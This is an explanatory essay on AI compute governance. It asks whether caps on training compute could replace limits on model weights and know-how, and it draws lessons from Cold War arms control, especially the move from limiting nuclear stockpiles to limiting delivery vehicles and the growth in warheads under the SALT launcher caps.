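# Can limits on computing power replace limits on AI model weights and know-how?

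## What would a compute cap limit, and what would it leave alone?

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") that developers use. Governments already practise mild forms of this. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of compute to train. A compute cap would go further and forbid anyone to exceed a stated amount. Most advocates of such caps want to slow or halt work on AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and they focus on compute because inspectors can see and count chips. Arms negotiators reasoned similarly when they limited missile launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could photograph only the launchers.

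A compute cap does not limit finished AI models, which people can copy like any other file, or the knowledge of how to build them. The dispute over compute caps is largely about how much that omission matters.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and training gives the weights useful values.

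The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the stages of developing an AI model. Developers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material, on human ratings of its answers, or on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

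Training a model consists of arithmetic, so the size of a training run can be measured in operations. Each operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

A developer's chips limit how many operations it can perform. The quality of the resulting model also depends on know-how, which covers the algorithms, the recipes for choosing and mixing data, and the practical skill of turning compute into a capable model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the transformer, the network design that most leading models now share. Its inventors had roughly as much data and compute as earlier researchers, but a better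 idea of how to use them.

Training produces a file of weights. To use the model, someone loads the file onto chips and gives it questions or tasks, which is called inference. Inference for all users together takes more of the world's AI compute than training does, but Sastry and colleagues roughly estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. A modest firm can therefore run a copy of a frontier model, even though training one is an industrial-scale project.

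### Chips, weights and know-how

The case for limiting chips rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues attribute to compute. It is detectable because a large training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. They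 expect this concentration to last for some years and think a coalition of governments could monitor production or, in the worst case, stop it.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* restates the same four properties for states that want to check on one another, and adds the premise that nobody can train a frontier model without a great deal of compute. The argument needs this premise because the four properties show only that governments could control chips, not that controlling chips would control what AI systems can do.

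The properties also have limits, several of which Sastry and colleagues point out. A satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, and some owners might build underground or inside other industrial plants. "Quantifiable" also covers two different quantities: the capacity of a cluster and the training compute of a model. An inspector can take a cluster's capacity from a specification sheet. Training compute depends on how the hardware was used over several months, and as of 2024 the field had no fully standard way to measure it. A cap on training requires a figure for training compute, but a count of chips gives only an upper limit on it.

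Weights are much harder to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in a modern model at hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes per weight, 200 billion weights fill 400 gigabytes and two trillion fill four terabytes. Ordinary disk drives hold that much, and a copy costs next to nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who copies the weights avoids the expense of training. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network, which the file itself may reveal. Nor can a developer recall the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It does help the defender that weights form a single large object. A developer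 can keep all copies on a few guarded machines, and the size of the file makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice.

Know-how has no such central copy. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) trace it to code, documents, office conversations and the minds of staff, and warn that an insight can leak through casual talk or a glance at a screen. They still think developers could slow the leakage considerably, though slowing it further would require more secrecy and reduce productivity more. Employment contracts provide limited help because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, researchers who change jobs take their general skill and tacit expertise with them. Know-how also has no unit of measurement, so a government could forbid publishing certain results or doing certain kinds of research, but it could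 not set a numerical ceiling on what its scientists understand. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also questions whether regulators would know which ideas to restrict.

The table gives Sastry and colleagues' scores on their four properties for compute, the two ingredients of know-how (algorithms and talent) and the trained model.

| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
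|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are unmeasured judgements by researchers who were arguing for compute governance. Even so, they do not make limits on weights look hopeless. The researchers rate the trained model "High" for concentration because few firms can produce a frontier model. Those firms can keep a model to themselves for as long as their security holds.

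### Physical and effective compute

A cap stated in FLOP limits arithmetic, and better know-how gets more out of the same arithmetic. Researchers join the two in a simple relation:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) makes an early comparison between the number of operations used to train the notable models of 2018 and the number that would have been needed to reach the same performance by enlarging the models of 2012. It estimates that more hardware and better methods together increased the effective compute available to the largest experiments by a factor of 7.5 million over those six years.

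If the law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and the efficiency of today's methods is set at 1, the largest lawful run provides 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. If methods become ten times as efficient, the same run does what would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP before. To hold effective compute at its original level, the government would have to divide the cap by ten, to 10²⁴ FLOP. More generally, the cap has to halve each time efficiency doubles. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that efficiency has recently doubled about every eight months.

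The relation is a simplification, and its flaws affect where to set a cap. It treats efficiency as one number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the gain from better methods depends heavily on the size of the run. For small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better methods might yield only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models over a decade. If future improvements follow that pattern, a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than a high one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but warns that methods may advance faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at producing new ones. A cap could then keep holding back the frontier while more and more developers reached earlier frontier capabilities without exceeding the cap.

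### Caps, thresholds and what they count

A developer who crosses a compute threshold takes on duties, such as reporting the run or submitting the model for tests, while one who crosses a compute cap breaks the law, even if both limits are set at the same number. Koopmanschap and Barten sort proposals for international agreements along these lines, into "strict" (the activity is illegal) and "regulated" (it needs a licence or monitoring). Licensing falls between a threshold and a cap, because an authority that can refuse a licence can turn a threshold into a cap case by case. The compute rules for training that governments have adopted so far are thresholds, and they rely on developers to report accurately. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical means of confirming the reported figures.

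Some caps apply to a single training run and limit the total FLOP used to train one model. They don't limit the number of runs, so a firm could train a dozen models just below the cap. Someone also has to add up the FLOP from every stage, including post-training, because a developer could otherwise pass off one large run as several small ones.

A cap on a cluster limits its speed, in FLOP per second, but the size of a training run also depends on how long it lasts. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second reaches 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days at full use. A cluster a hundred times slower takes a little over three years. A cluster cap therefore delays large runs, perhaps by enough to make them pointless, but a patient developer can still complete one. It is also hard to define a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025)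 calls a cluster large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if those chips are in many different places. There is reason to count dispersed chips together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that progress in distributed training, which links separate sites into one run, may make small clusters useful in combination.

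The broadest cap would limit the total stock of chips, or the number that factories may produce each year. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a limit on production. Such a limit would restrict both training and inference, so unlike a cap on training runs or training clusters, it would restrain how widely people could run existing models. It would also affect ordinary users, because much of the world's AI compute goes to serving them.

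Some proposals combine limits on compute with limits on know-how. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a plan in which the two depend on each other. They would ban the largest training runs, supervise mid-sized ones and forbid any sizeable group of AI chips outside monitored facilities. They would also restrict research, because they expect better algorithms to keep improving AI systems even if no run exceeds the cap.

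### When a cap would count as a substitute

The claim that a compute cap can replace limits on weights and know-how is stronger. It means the cap would achieve what those limits would have achieved, even with people free to copy, sell and publish weights and researchers free to improve their methods. The cap has to pass three tests, which are close to the assumptions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies behind any compute threshold.

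One test is whether outsiders can check the cap. Inspectors need to establish what declared chips have been computing and find chips that nobody declared. An agreement between rivals needs more certainty here than a domestic law, since a government can search and punish its own companies.

Another question is whether someone could still obtain the kind of model the cap exists to prevent, even if every developer obeyed it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that limiting compute is a poor way to control specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. The problem also arises with general-purpose models. Someone may obtain weights trained before the cap took effect and improve them through post-training,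 or may use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, and a cap on pre-training alone would limit neither.

The cap must also do this for long enough, and how long that is depends on what the time is for. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build superhuman systems safely. A government that wants two years to prepare its defences needs the cap to work for far less time. It also matters whether a model is dangerous because it reaches a fixed level of capability or because it is ahead of all others. Heim and colleagues argue that, as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best will come from a few developers with enormous clusters,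 whom governments can watch. That is somewhat reassuring if only the leading model is dangerous, but much less so if the danger begins at a fixed level, because better methods let smaller and smaller clusters reach it.

A government can respond by lowering the cap as methods improve, but a lower cap is harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably pick out a data centre with the capacity of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard high-end chip, if its owner makes no effort to hide it. A facility with a hundred such chips fits into a twelve-metre shipping container and looks no different from other commercial equipment on the outside.

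## Why did arms negotiators turn from nuclear stockpiles to delivery vehicles?

The explosive part of an atomic bomb is a few kilograms of fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This is far smaller than a shipping container of chips, and a state can hide it almost anywhere. The first plans for nuclear disarmament still tried to control this material. By the 1960s, governments could no longer check how much of it already existed, so the main proposals dealt with things that are harder to hide: the plants that make the material, and the missiles and bombers that carry the bombs, which negotiators call delivery vehicles.

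### How the stockpiles went out of account

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have eliminated nuclear weapons and reserved all fissile material for peaceful uses. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968), a study that began as work for the US disarmament agency, explains that inspectors could have verified the plan at the time because the United States was the only producer of fissile material. They could have accounted for everything it had already made and everything that anyone made later. The plan failed, and by 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had produced so much fissile material that nobody could work out the total accurately enough to guarantee that no weapons remained.

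Suppose, for illustration, that a state has made 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, that its accounts are accurate to within 1%, and that a bomb takes 25 kilograms. Up to 5 tonnes could be missing without anyone being able to tell, which is enough for 200 bombs. The amount in doubt grows with the amount produced. If the state had made only 500 kilograms, equally accurate accounts would leave 5 kilograms in doubt, too little for one bomb.

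An error of 1% was also optimistic for the period. Wainhouse and colleagues describe a new commercial plant for separating plutonium whose accounts balanced to within 2% of the material passing through it. American government studies of uranium enrichment plants concluded that, even with inspectors present, 0.5% of the material might go missing at best, and 10% or more in unfavourable conditions. Records from years without inspectors were unlikely to be more accurate.

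### The Soviet admission of May 1955

For years the Soviet Union had demanded a ban on nuclear weapons regardless of how it would be verified. It dropped that demand in September 1954. On 10 May 1955, in a proposal to the United Nations subcommittee on disarmament, it admitted that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspection and making atomic and hydrogen bombs in secret (Clemens and Griffiths, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, 1965). An agreement that claimed to allow inspection of industry would therefore create a false sense of security. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said the next day that "it is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

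As Clemens and Griffiths point out, the proposal contradicted itself, since it still called for complete nuclear disarmament. To get round this, the Soviet government suggested that the great powers first settle the main disputes of the Cold War, so that they trusted one another more. Meanwhile, observers at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields would watch for preparations for a surprise attack. These observers could not have found a hidden bomb, but they would have seen troops and aircraft moving, so even a plan to abolish nuclear weapons relied in practice on watching what was visible.

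Some American officials were already drawing the same conclusion. Sixteen days after the Soviet proposal, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, Harold Stassen, presented a new policy to the National Security Council. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Stassen recommended that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons, and he raised the question of concentrating on delivery systems instead. Eisenhower agreed that a ban offered little hope, and he thought Stassen's report had paid too little attention to aircraft, submarines and intercontinental missiles. Stassen replied that if both sides stopped improving their means of delivery, this would limit the damage each could do to the other.

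Western ministers said much of this openly when they met their Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, in Geneva that November. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* summarises their speeches. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that nobody yet knew of an effective system for controlling nuclear weapons. Antoine Pinay of France thought a general disarmament plan was impossible for the moment and wanted to begin with smaller measures. Harold Macmillan of Britain recalled the Soviet admission that states could evade control, and argued that it was misleading to concede this while calling for a total ban. He thought a small error or deception might not matter much with conventional weapons but would be decisive with nuclear ones.

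Macmillan's argument is strongest against a complete ban. If two rivals had agreed to keep no bombs, one that hid 200 could threaten to destroy the other, but the same 200 would make little difference if each side openly kept 5,000. Stassen had reasoned this way in May, when he told the Council that he would not be particularly worried if the Soviet Union smuggled a few bombs to China, because the United States would still have its great nuclear force. The 1955 admission made nuclear abolition look unverifiable, but the same accounting error may be tolerable under a limit that leaves both sides heavily armed.

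### Jules Moch's proposal

In such cases, the French government wanted no disarmament without control and no control without disarmament, but all the disarmament that inspectors could currently control. Klein (1972) quotes this principle as a slogan in *Désarmement ou « Arms Control »*. Jules Moch, who led the French delegation and had helped shape the policy, applied it to nuclear weapons in a speech to the political committee of the UN General Assembly on 22 October 1959.

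Moch reasoned that inspectors could no longer verify that states had converted all their military material to peaceful use, but could still verify that states had got rid of the vehicles that carried nuclear weapons. Without such vehicles, he argued, a state could not use its bombs at a distance, however many it had hidden. He therefore wanted negotiators to give high priority to measures against the vehicles. States would first cap the number of vehicles at existing levels, and would later give up making or possessing them at all.

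According to Klein, Moch also warned that missile and satellite technology would soon pass a "point of no return", after which inspection would offer no guarantee and the arms race would continue unchecked. One reason was that launchers were becoming mobile. Inspectors can return to a fixed launching site and check that its number of missiles has not changed. A mobile launcher may have moved by the time they arrive, and if they see a launcher in each of two places on different days, they may not be able to tell whether they have seen two launchers or the same one twice. Moch's case for limiting delivery vehicles therefore depended on the technology of 1959 and might not hold as that technology changed.

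Other delegates took up the idea somewhat cautiously. In the debate six days later, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament*, the Belgian delegate explained that controlling the vehicles would make up for the impossibility of controlling stocks. The Turkish delegate thought the vehicles might be a good subject for a technical study, but he insisted that any reduction in nuclear weapons and vehicles should go together with cuts in conventional forces. Otherwise, a state with a large army would gain from nuclear disarmament.

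France's position was awkward because it was about to test its first atomic bomb in the Sahara. A critic of the test, whose speech is in the UN General Assembly record for 9 November, found this paradoxical given what Moch had said. President de Gaulle adopted the proposal at a press conference the next day. He promised that if the United Nations began by placing these "vehicles of death" under international control, France would obey the new law at once. This was easier for France to promise than for the United States or the Soviet Union, because France did not yet have a nuclear force to give up.

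### The Soviet version of June 1960

Ten states, five from each military alliance, discussed disarmament in Geneva in the spring of 1960. The Soviet plan at first left the destruction of nuclear weapons and missiles to its third and last stage. After France argued for starting with delivery vehicles, the Soviet government circulated a revised plan on 2 June. The new plan moved the destruction of delivery vehicles and the closure of all foreign military bases to the first stage, and the destruction of nuclear weapons to the second.

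Clemens and Griffiths explain that the United States and Britain found the plan unacceptable because they relied on bombers, missiles and overseas bases to deter a Soviet attack and would have lost all of them at the outset. The plan also provided no way to verify the result. International inspectors would have counted only the installations and forces that a government declared it was eliminating. They could have watched a country destroy a hundred missiles without learning whether it had another hundred elsewhere.

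TIME's *DISARMAMENT*, an American news report from the talks, dismissed the plan as a reshuffle of old Soviet proposals, but conceded that Moch's idea gave them "an air of sweet reason". The British government took the idea more seriously. According to Hansard (1960), the official record of debates, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament in July that Britain generally sympathized with giving delivery vehicles more priority. He added that France had never proposed this in isolation from all other disarmament measures, and that he thought France was right. The talks had already ended by then, because the Soviet delegation and its allies had walked out on 27 June, just as the United States was about to present a revised plan that went further on delivery vehicles than its earlier one.

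Klein gives a less charitable account of why Moch's idea failed. He thinks the two superpowers wanted to manage the balance between them and preserve their nuclear monopoly, and never sought real disarmament. The Soviets had responded fairly favourably to the French idea, but he does not think either superpower shared France's aim. Klein writes as a defender of French policy, and his theory does not explain everything, since the dispute over inspection was substantial and continued after the talks had collapsed.

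In September 1961 the American and Soviet governments agreed on principles for future negotiations, including the eventual elimination of all means of delivering nuclear weapons. The Americans also wanted inspectors to confirm both that states had made the agreed reductions and that the forces they kept were no larger than agreed. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, rejected the second check, which his government called "inspection over armaments". That check is the more important one for a cap, because a cap limits the forces each side keeps.

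### Two American proposals to cap what inspectors could watch

On 21 January 1964, President Johnson sent several proposals to the eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva, including a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons and a freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic delivery vehicles. Neither of these measures required finding out how many bombs existed.

#### The production cutoff

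Under the cutoff, states would have stopped making fissile material for bombs but could still have made it for power stations and other peaceful uses. They would have kept their existing stockpiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that already inspected some civilian reactors, would have done much of the checking. Wainhouse and colleagues examine what this would have meant at each kind of plant.

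Reactors were the easiest facilities to safeguard. Their fuel comes in sealed elements that are too radioactive to handle for months after use, so an operator could not easily remove material on the spot.

Chemical separation plants, which dissolve spent fuel and extract plutonium in a form that bomb-makers can use, would have been harder to inspect. Inspectors can measure what comes out, but the fuel going in is too radioactive to measure exactly, so they have to estimate its contents from the design and operating record of the reactor that used it. A 1967 study of a plant in West Valley, New York, made the task look more manageable. The plant shut down every 25 to 30 days to account for material stuck in its pipes, so discrepancies were found quickly. The study recommended 18 resident staff at a cost of $500,000 a year. The accounting margin of two percent of the plant's throughput would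 still have been a sizeable amount of fissile material, but an operator who repeatedly took that much would have created a noticeable bias in the accounts.

The world had only seven large uranium enrichment plants, each costing more than a billion dollars, but they were hard to inspect because their technology was secret. Inspectors who learned it could have helped other countries build bombs, so the United States offered access only to the perimeter of the process buildings. Inspectors would have measured each plant's electricity supply, the uranium entering it, and the product and waste leaving it to estimate how much it could produce. Earlier American studies had concluded that such inspection would need 200 or 300 people per plant and would not work without some access inside the perimeter.

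Wainhouse and colleagues thought these weaknesses mattered less than they seemed to, for the same reason Stassen was relaxed about a few smuggled bombs. Nobody could measure the stockpiles, so there was little point in tracking every kilogram inside a working plant. Inspectors only had to catch diversions that were large compared with the material a state already had. They would also have depended on national intelligence services to find secret plants, because no known method could rule them out.

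The cutoff made only modest progress. Wainhouse and colleagues attribute this partly to the Soviet Union's expectation that it would bring more intrusion than it was worth. Some Western estimates supported that view, putting the inspection force at between 10,000 and 45,000 people. Wainhouse and colleagues believed a much smaller organisation would be enough. But however many inspectors there were, both superpowers would have had to open their nuclear industries to foreigners, and the cutoff would not have removed any of their existing bombs.

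#### The freeze on delivery vehicles

The freeze came closer to Moch's idea. It covered land-based missiles with a range of at least 1,000 kilometres, ship- and submarine-launched missiles with a range of at least 100 kilometres, bombers weighing at least 25 tonnes empty, and missile defences. Factories could have made these weapons only to replace losses and missiles used in training, one for one and within small annual quotas. States could have built or improved launchers only under similar rules.

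Inspectors would have tracked new missiles, starting from a list of production facilities that each state declared, without having to verify how many missiles already existed. They would have checked that closed factories stayed closed, monitored the remaining production, observed rocket launches, and confirmed that a state had destroyed or lost any missile it wanted to replace. Wainhouse and colleagues estimate that a hundred declared plants in one country would have required a staff of 755 to 1,970, depending on who provided support and how many shifts the factories worked. Most inspectors would have needed no special equipment because they could identify the weapons by shape and size.

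That method could miss violations. An inspector looking at the outside of a missile could not see an improved engine or guidance system. Inspectors could also easily miss an undeclared mobile launcher, especially one improvised from ordinary parts, which is the problem Moch had foreseen. States might also convert transport aircraft into bombers or hold back rockets built for space flight. The United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of these rockets, having put more than 400 spacecraft into orbit by 1967. The American proposal therefore called for notice of every space launch and for monitoring the production of aircraft and space rockets.

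The proposal also banned test flights of new types of missile, so that neither side could make up for limits on numbers by building better missiles. As in the rest of the proposal, the Americans tried to limit something visible because they could not limit missile research itself. Radar and observers at test sites can detect a flight but not a design on paper. The ban would have worked because armed forces are reluctant to rely on a weapon that nobody has tested.

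The freeze probably failed for much the same reason as the cutoff. It would have placed foreign inspectors in missile and aircraft factories while both sides kept their existing forces, and Zorin had refused a very similar arrangement in 1961. It would also have preserved the existing ratio of forces when the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles, as it was in 1964. The superpowers did not agree to limit their offensive launchers until 1972, in the first SALT agreements.

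### The general argument for capping what can be verified

The reasoning behind Moch's proposal and the freeze does not depend on anything peculiar to nuclear weapons. It has three premises:

1. The dangerous thing cannot do the harm in question without the capped item.
2. Other parties can count the capped item well enough that any they miss would be too few to matter.
3. A state that breaks the cap needs longer to build more of the item, or to find a substitute, than the others need to notice and respond.

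If all three hold, a cap on the item limits the harm even when nobody knows how much of the dangerous thing exists.

The first premise was never quite true of missiles and bombers, since some artillery can fire nuclear shells and a transport aircraft can carry a bomb. Moch could reply that he only meant to prevent states from using their bombs at a distance, and that improvised carriers are poorly suited to that use. Even so, a cap based on this premise misses any carrier left off its list. It also limits the number of carriers without limiting what each can do, which is why the Americans wanted to freeze their characteristics as well.

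A cap becomes harder to verify as the parties lower it, even if the inspectors are as good as before, because the count has to be more accurate. Ten hidden missiles matter little to a country that faces a thousand declared ones, but they could be decisive if the agreed number is zero.

Inspectors can visit less often when missiles take a long time to replace. The designers of the freeze thought occasional surprise visits to closed factories would be enough, because a factory needs many months to set up a missile production line and reach a reasonable output. If a factory could produce a missile force in a week, an inspector who came every three months would mostly learn about violations after the missiles had been built.

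The production cutoff fits the argument only in part. Enrichment plants are enormous, expensive and slow to build, so they fit the second and third premises well. A country with no fissile material cannot make a bomb unless it builds such a plant or a reactor, or gets the material from someone else. But the first premise is false for a country that already has a stockpile, because it can go to war without producing more. Closing that country's plants would only have stopped the stockpile from growing.

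## What happened when launchers were capped and warheads were not?

The 1972 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. It followed Moch's idea of limiting delivery vehicles. Over the next fifteen years, the number of missile launchers on the two sides changed little, but the number of warheads on American missiles doubled and the number on Soviet missiles rose almost fivefold.

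### The ceilings of 1972

The five-year *Interim Agreement* (1972) banned building new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Most of these launchers were silos, shafts in the ground that each hold one missile. The text does not give a total number of launchers. Firmage and Henry's 1975 law article, *Vladivostok and Beyond*, traces the usual figures of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers to a briefing that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, gave to Congress.

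A Protocol to the agreement sets exact limits on submarine launch tubes, which some later accounts misstate. *SALT II*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official history, puts the American limit at 744 tubes, but the Protocol sets it at 710.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in service or under construction in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
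| Maximum number of submarine launch tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum number of modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country could go from its existing number of tubes to the maximum only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The Soviet Union could therefore move part of its missile force to sea but could not use the higher submarine limit to enlarge the whole force.

Each side checked the other's compliance without inspectors, using its own satellites and other sensors, which the agreement calls "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal things from them. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but not missiles inside a factory or a warehouse. Outside observers also could not tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress,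 concludes that the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor.

The 1972 agreement left warheads uncapped for political as well as technical reasons. The United States was ahead in warheads because in 1970 it had begun to fit its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. According to the Department of Defense, the Soviet Union received higher launcher ceilings to offset this lead and the better accuracy of American missiles. A limit on MIRVs would have upset that bargain. Such a limit might have been verifiable, at least before the missiles entered service, because radar can observe a test flight in which a missile releases several warheads.

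It also allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. They could not enlarge a silo by more than 10–15% or convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. According to Firmage and Henry, the American government told the Soviets that it would regard any missile above 70 cubic metres as heavy. The Soviet SS-11, a light missile, measured 69. By 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing some SS-11s with the SS-19, which was about 50% larger and could lift 7,500 pounds instead of 2,500, so the same number of launchers could deliver much more. Some members of Congress called this a violation, although the Soviet government had never accepted the American definition.

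### How warheads multiplied under the cap

The American ICBM force shows how this worked. In 1969 it had 1,054 launchers, and every missile carried one warhead except for ten that carried a radio transmitter for sending launch orders. Over the next six years, the Air Force installed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each in place of missiles that had one. The new total was:

- 54 Titan II missiles with one warhead each: 54 warheads
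- 450 Minuteman II missiles, of which 440 had one warhead and ten had the transmitter: 440 warheads
- 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each: 1,650 warheads

That makes 2,144 warheads, about twice as many as before, with no additional silos. The increase was even larger at sea. The Navy eventually put the new Poseidon missile on 31 submarines, each with 16 tubes (Norris and Cochran, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, 1997). Each Poseidon could carry up to ten separately aimed warheads, so the 496 tubes could now cover as many as 4,960 targets instead of 496.

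The best continuous figures for both countries come from researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation. The table below adds up the land-based and submarine-based missiles in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, and leaves out bombers, which SALT I did not limit.

| End of year | US missile launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
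|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1982 | 1,593 | 7,131 | 2,388 | 8,336 |
| 1987 | 1,640 | 7,932 | 2,380 | 9,582 |

The increase in Soviet launchers came from submarines, many of them already under construction in 1972. Strategic warheads, meaning those for long-range use against the other superpower, also increased. If bombers are included, the American count rose from 7,601 to 13,002 and the Soviet count from 2,573 to 10,442. The total American nuclear stockpile had already peaked in 1967, at 31,255 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The growth after 1972 was therefore in the weapons that SALT was about, while the total stockpile never returned to its 1967 peak.

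The Soviet figures are estimates and probably somewhat high, because Norris and colleagues generally assume that a Soviet missile with MIRVs carried as many warheads as it could, which was unlikely to be true of all of them. The Pentagon's published estimates were lower for both countries but also rose steeply, from 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 to 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981.

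MIRVs also made equal numbers of launchers less reassuring. Suppose each side has 1,000 silos and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 missiles can destroy only 500 silos. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Each side then has more reason to fire first in a crisis, and more reason to fear that the other will. American officials disagreed about how real this danger was. According to the Department of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972 considered a successful Soviet strike on American silos extremely difficult, if not impossible. National Security Council staff pointed out that American submarines could retaliate even if the silos were destroyed.

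The growth in warheads was foreseeable. In 1974 the two governments agreed on the outline of a second treaty, under which each could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, including 1,320 with MIRVs. Firmage and Henry calculated a year later that these limits would let the Soviet Union go from 1,410 warheads on its land-based missiles to 6,700 or more by 1985. According to Norris and colleagues, it had about 6,400 such warheads in 1985.

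### How later treaties counted warheads

SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979, limited each to a combined 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Within that number, at most 1,200 launchers could hold missiles with MIRVs, and at most 820 of those could be on land. The treaty still did not limit the total number of warheads, and *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes it as only a moderate restraint on MIRVs.

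To apply the limit of 1,200, each side had to know which of the other's launchers held missiles with MIRVs. This was difficult because the Soviet Union had tested some types of missile both with one warhead and with several. The negotiators solved the problem with a rule known as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", which counted every missile of a type as having MIRVs if a country had ever tested that type with them. They also agreed on visible differences between certain weapons, so that each side could tell them apart by satellite.

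The rule was based on the load a missile type carried in flight tests, which the other side could observe, instead of the hidden load of each missile in its silo. Lowenthal cites testimony by Harold Brown, the US secretary of defense, that a new weapon needs 20 to 30 test flights before its owner can rely on it. A country could hardly keep so many flights secret. But it could encrypt the data the missile sent back to the ground, and the two governments argued about this for years.

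The drawback of the rule became clear in 1982, when President Reagan proposed limiting each side to 5,000 missile warheads. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three, and had tested the Poseidon with 14 but deployed it with nine or ten. Lowenthal calculated that 550 Minuteman IIIs and 320 Poseidons carried between 4,530 and 4,850 warheads but would count as 8,330 if each missile had the largest load ever tested. The United States would have had to scrap some of these missiles even though they carried fewer than 5,000 warheads. It would also have had a reason to fill the remaining missiles, since a Minuteman III with three warheads would have counted the same as one with seven. With fewer launchers on each side, an attacker would have had fewer targets to destroy.

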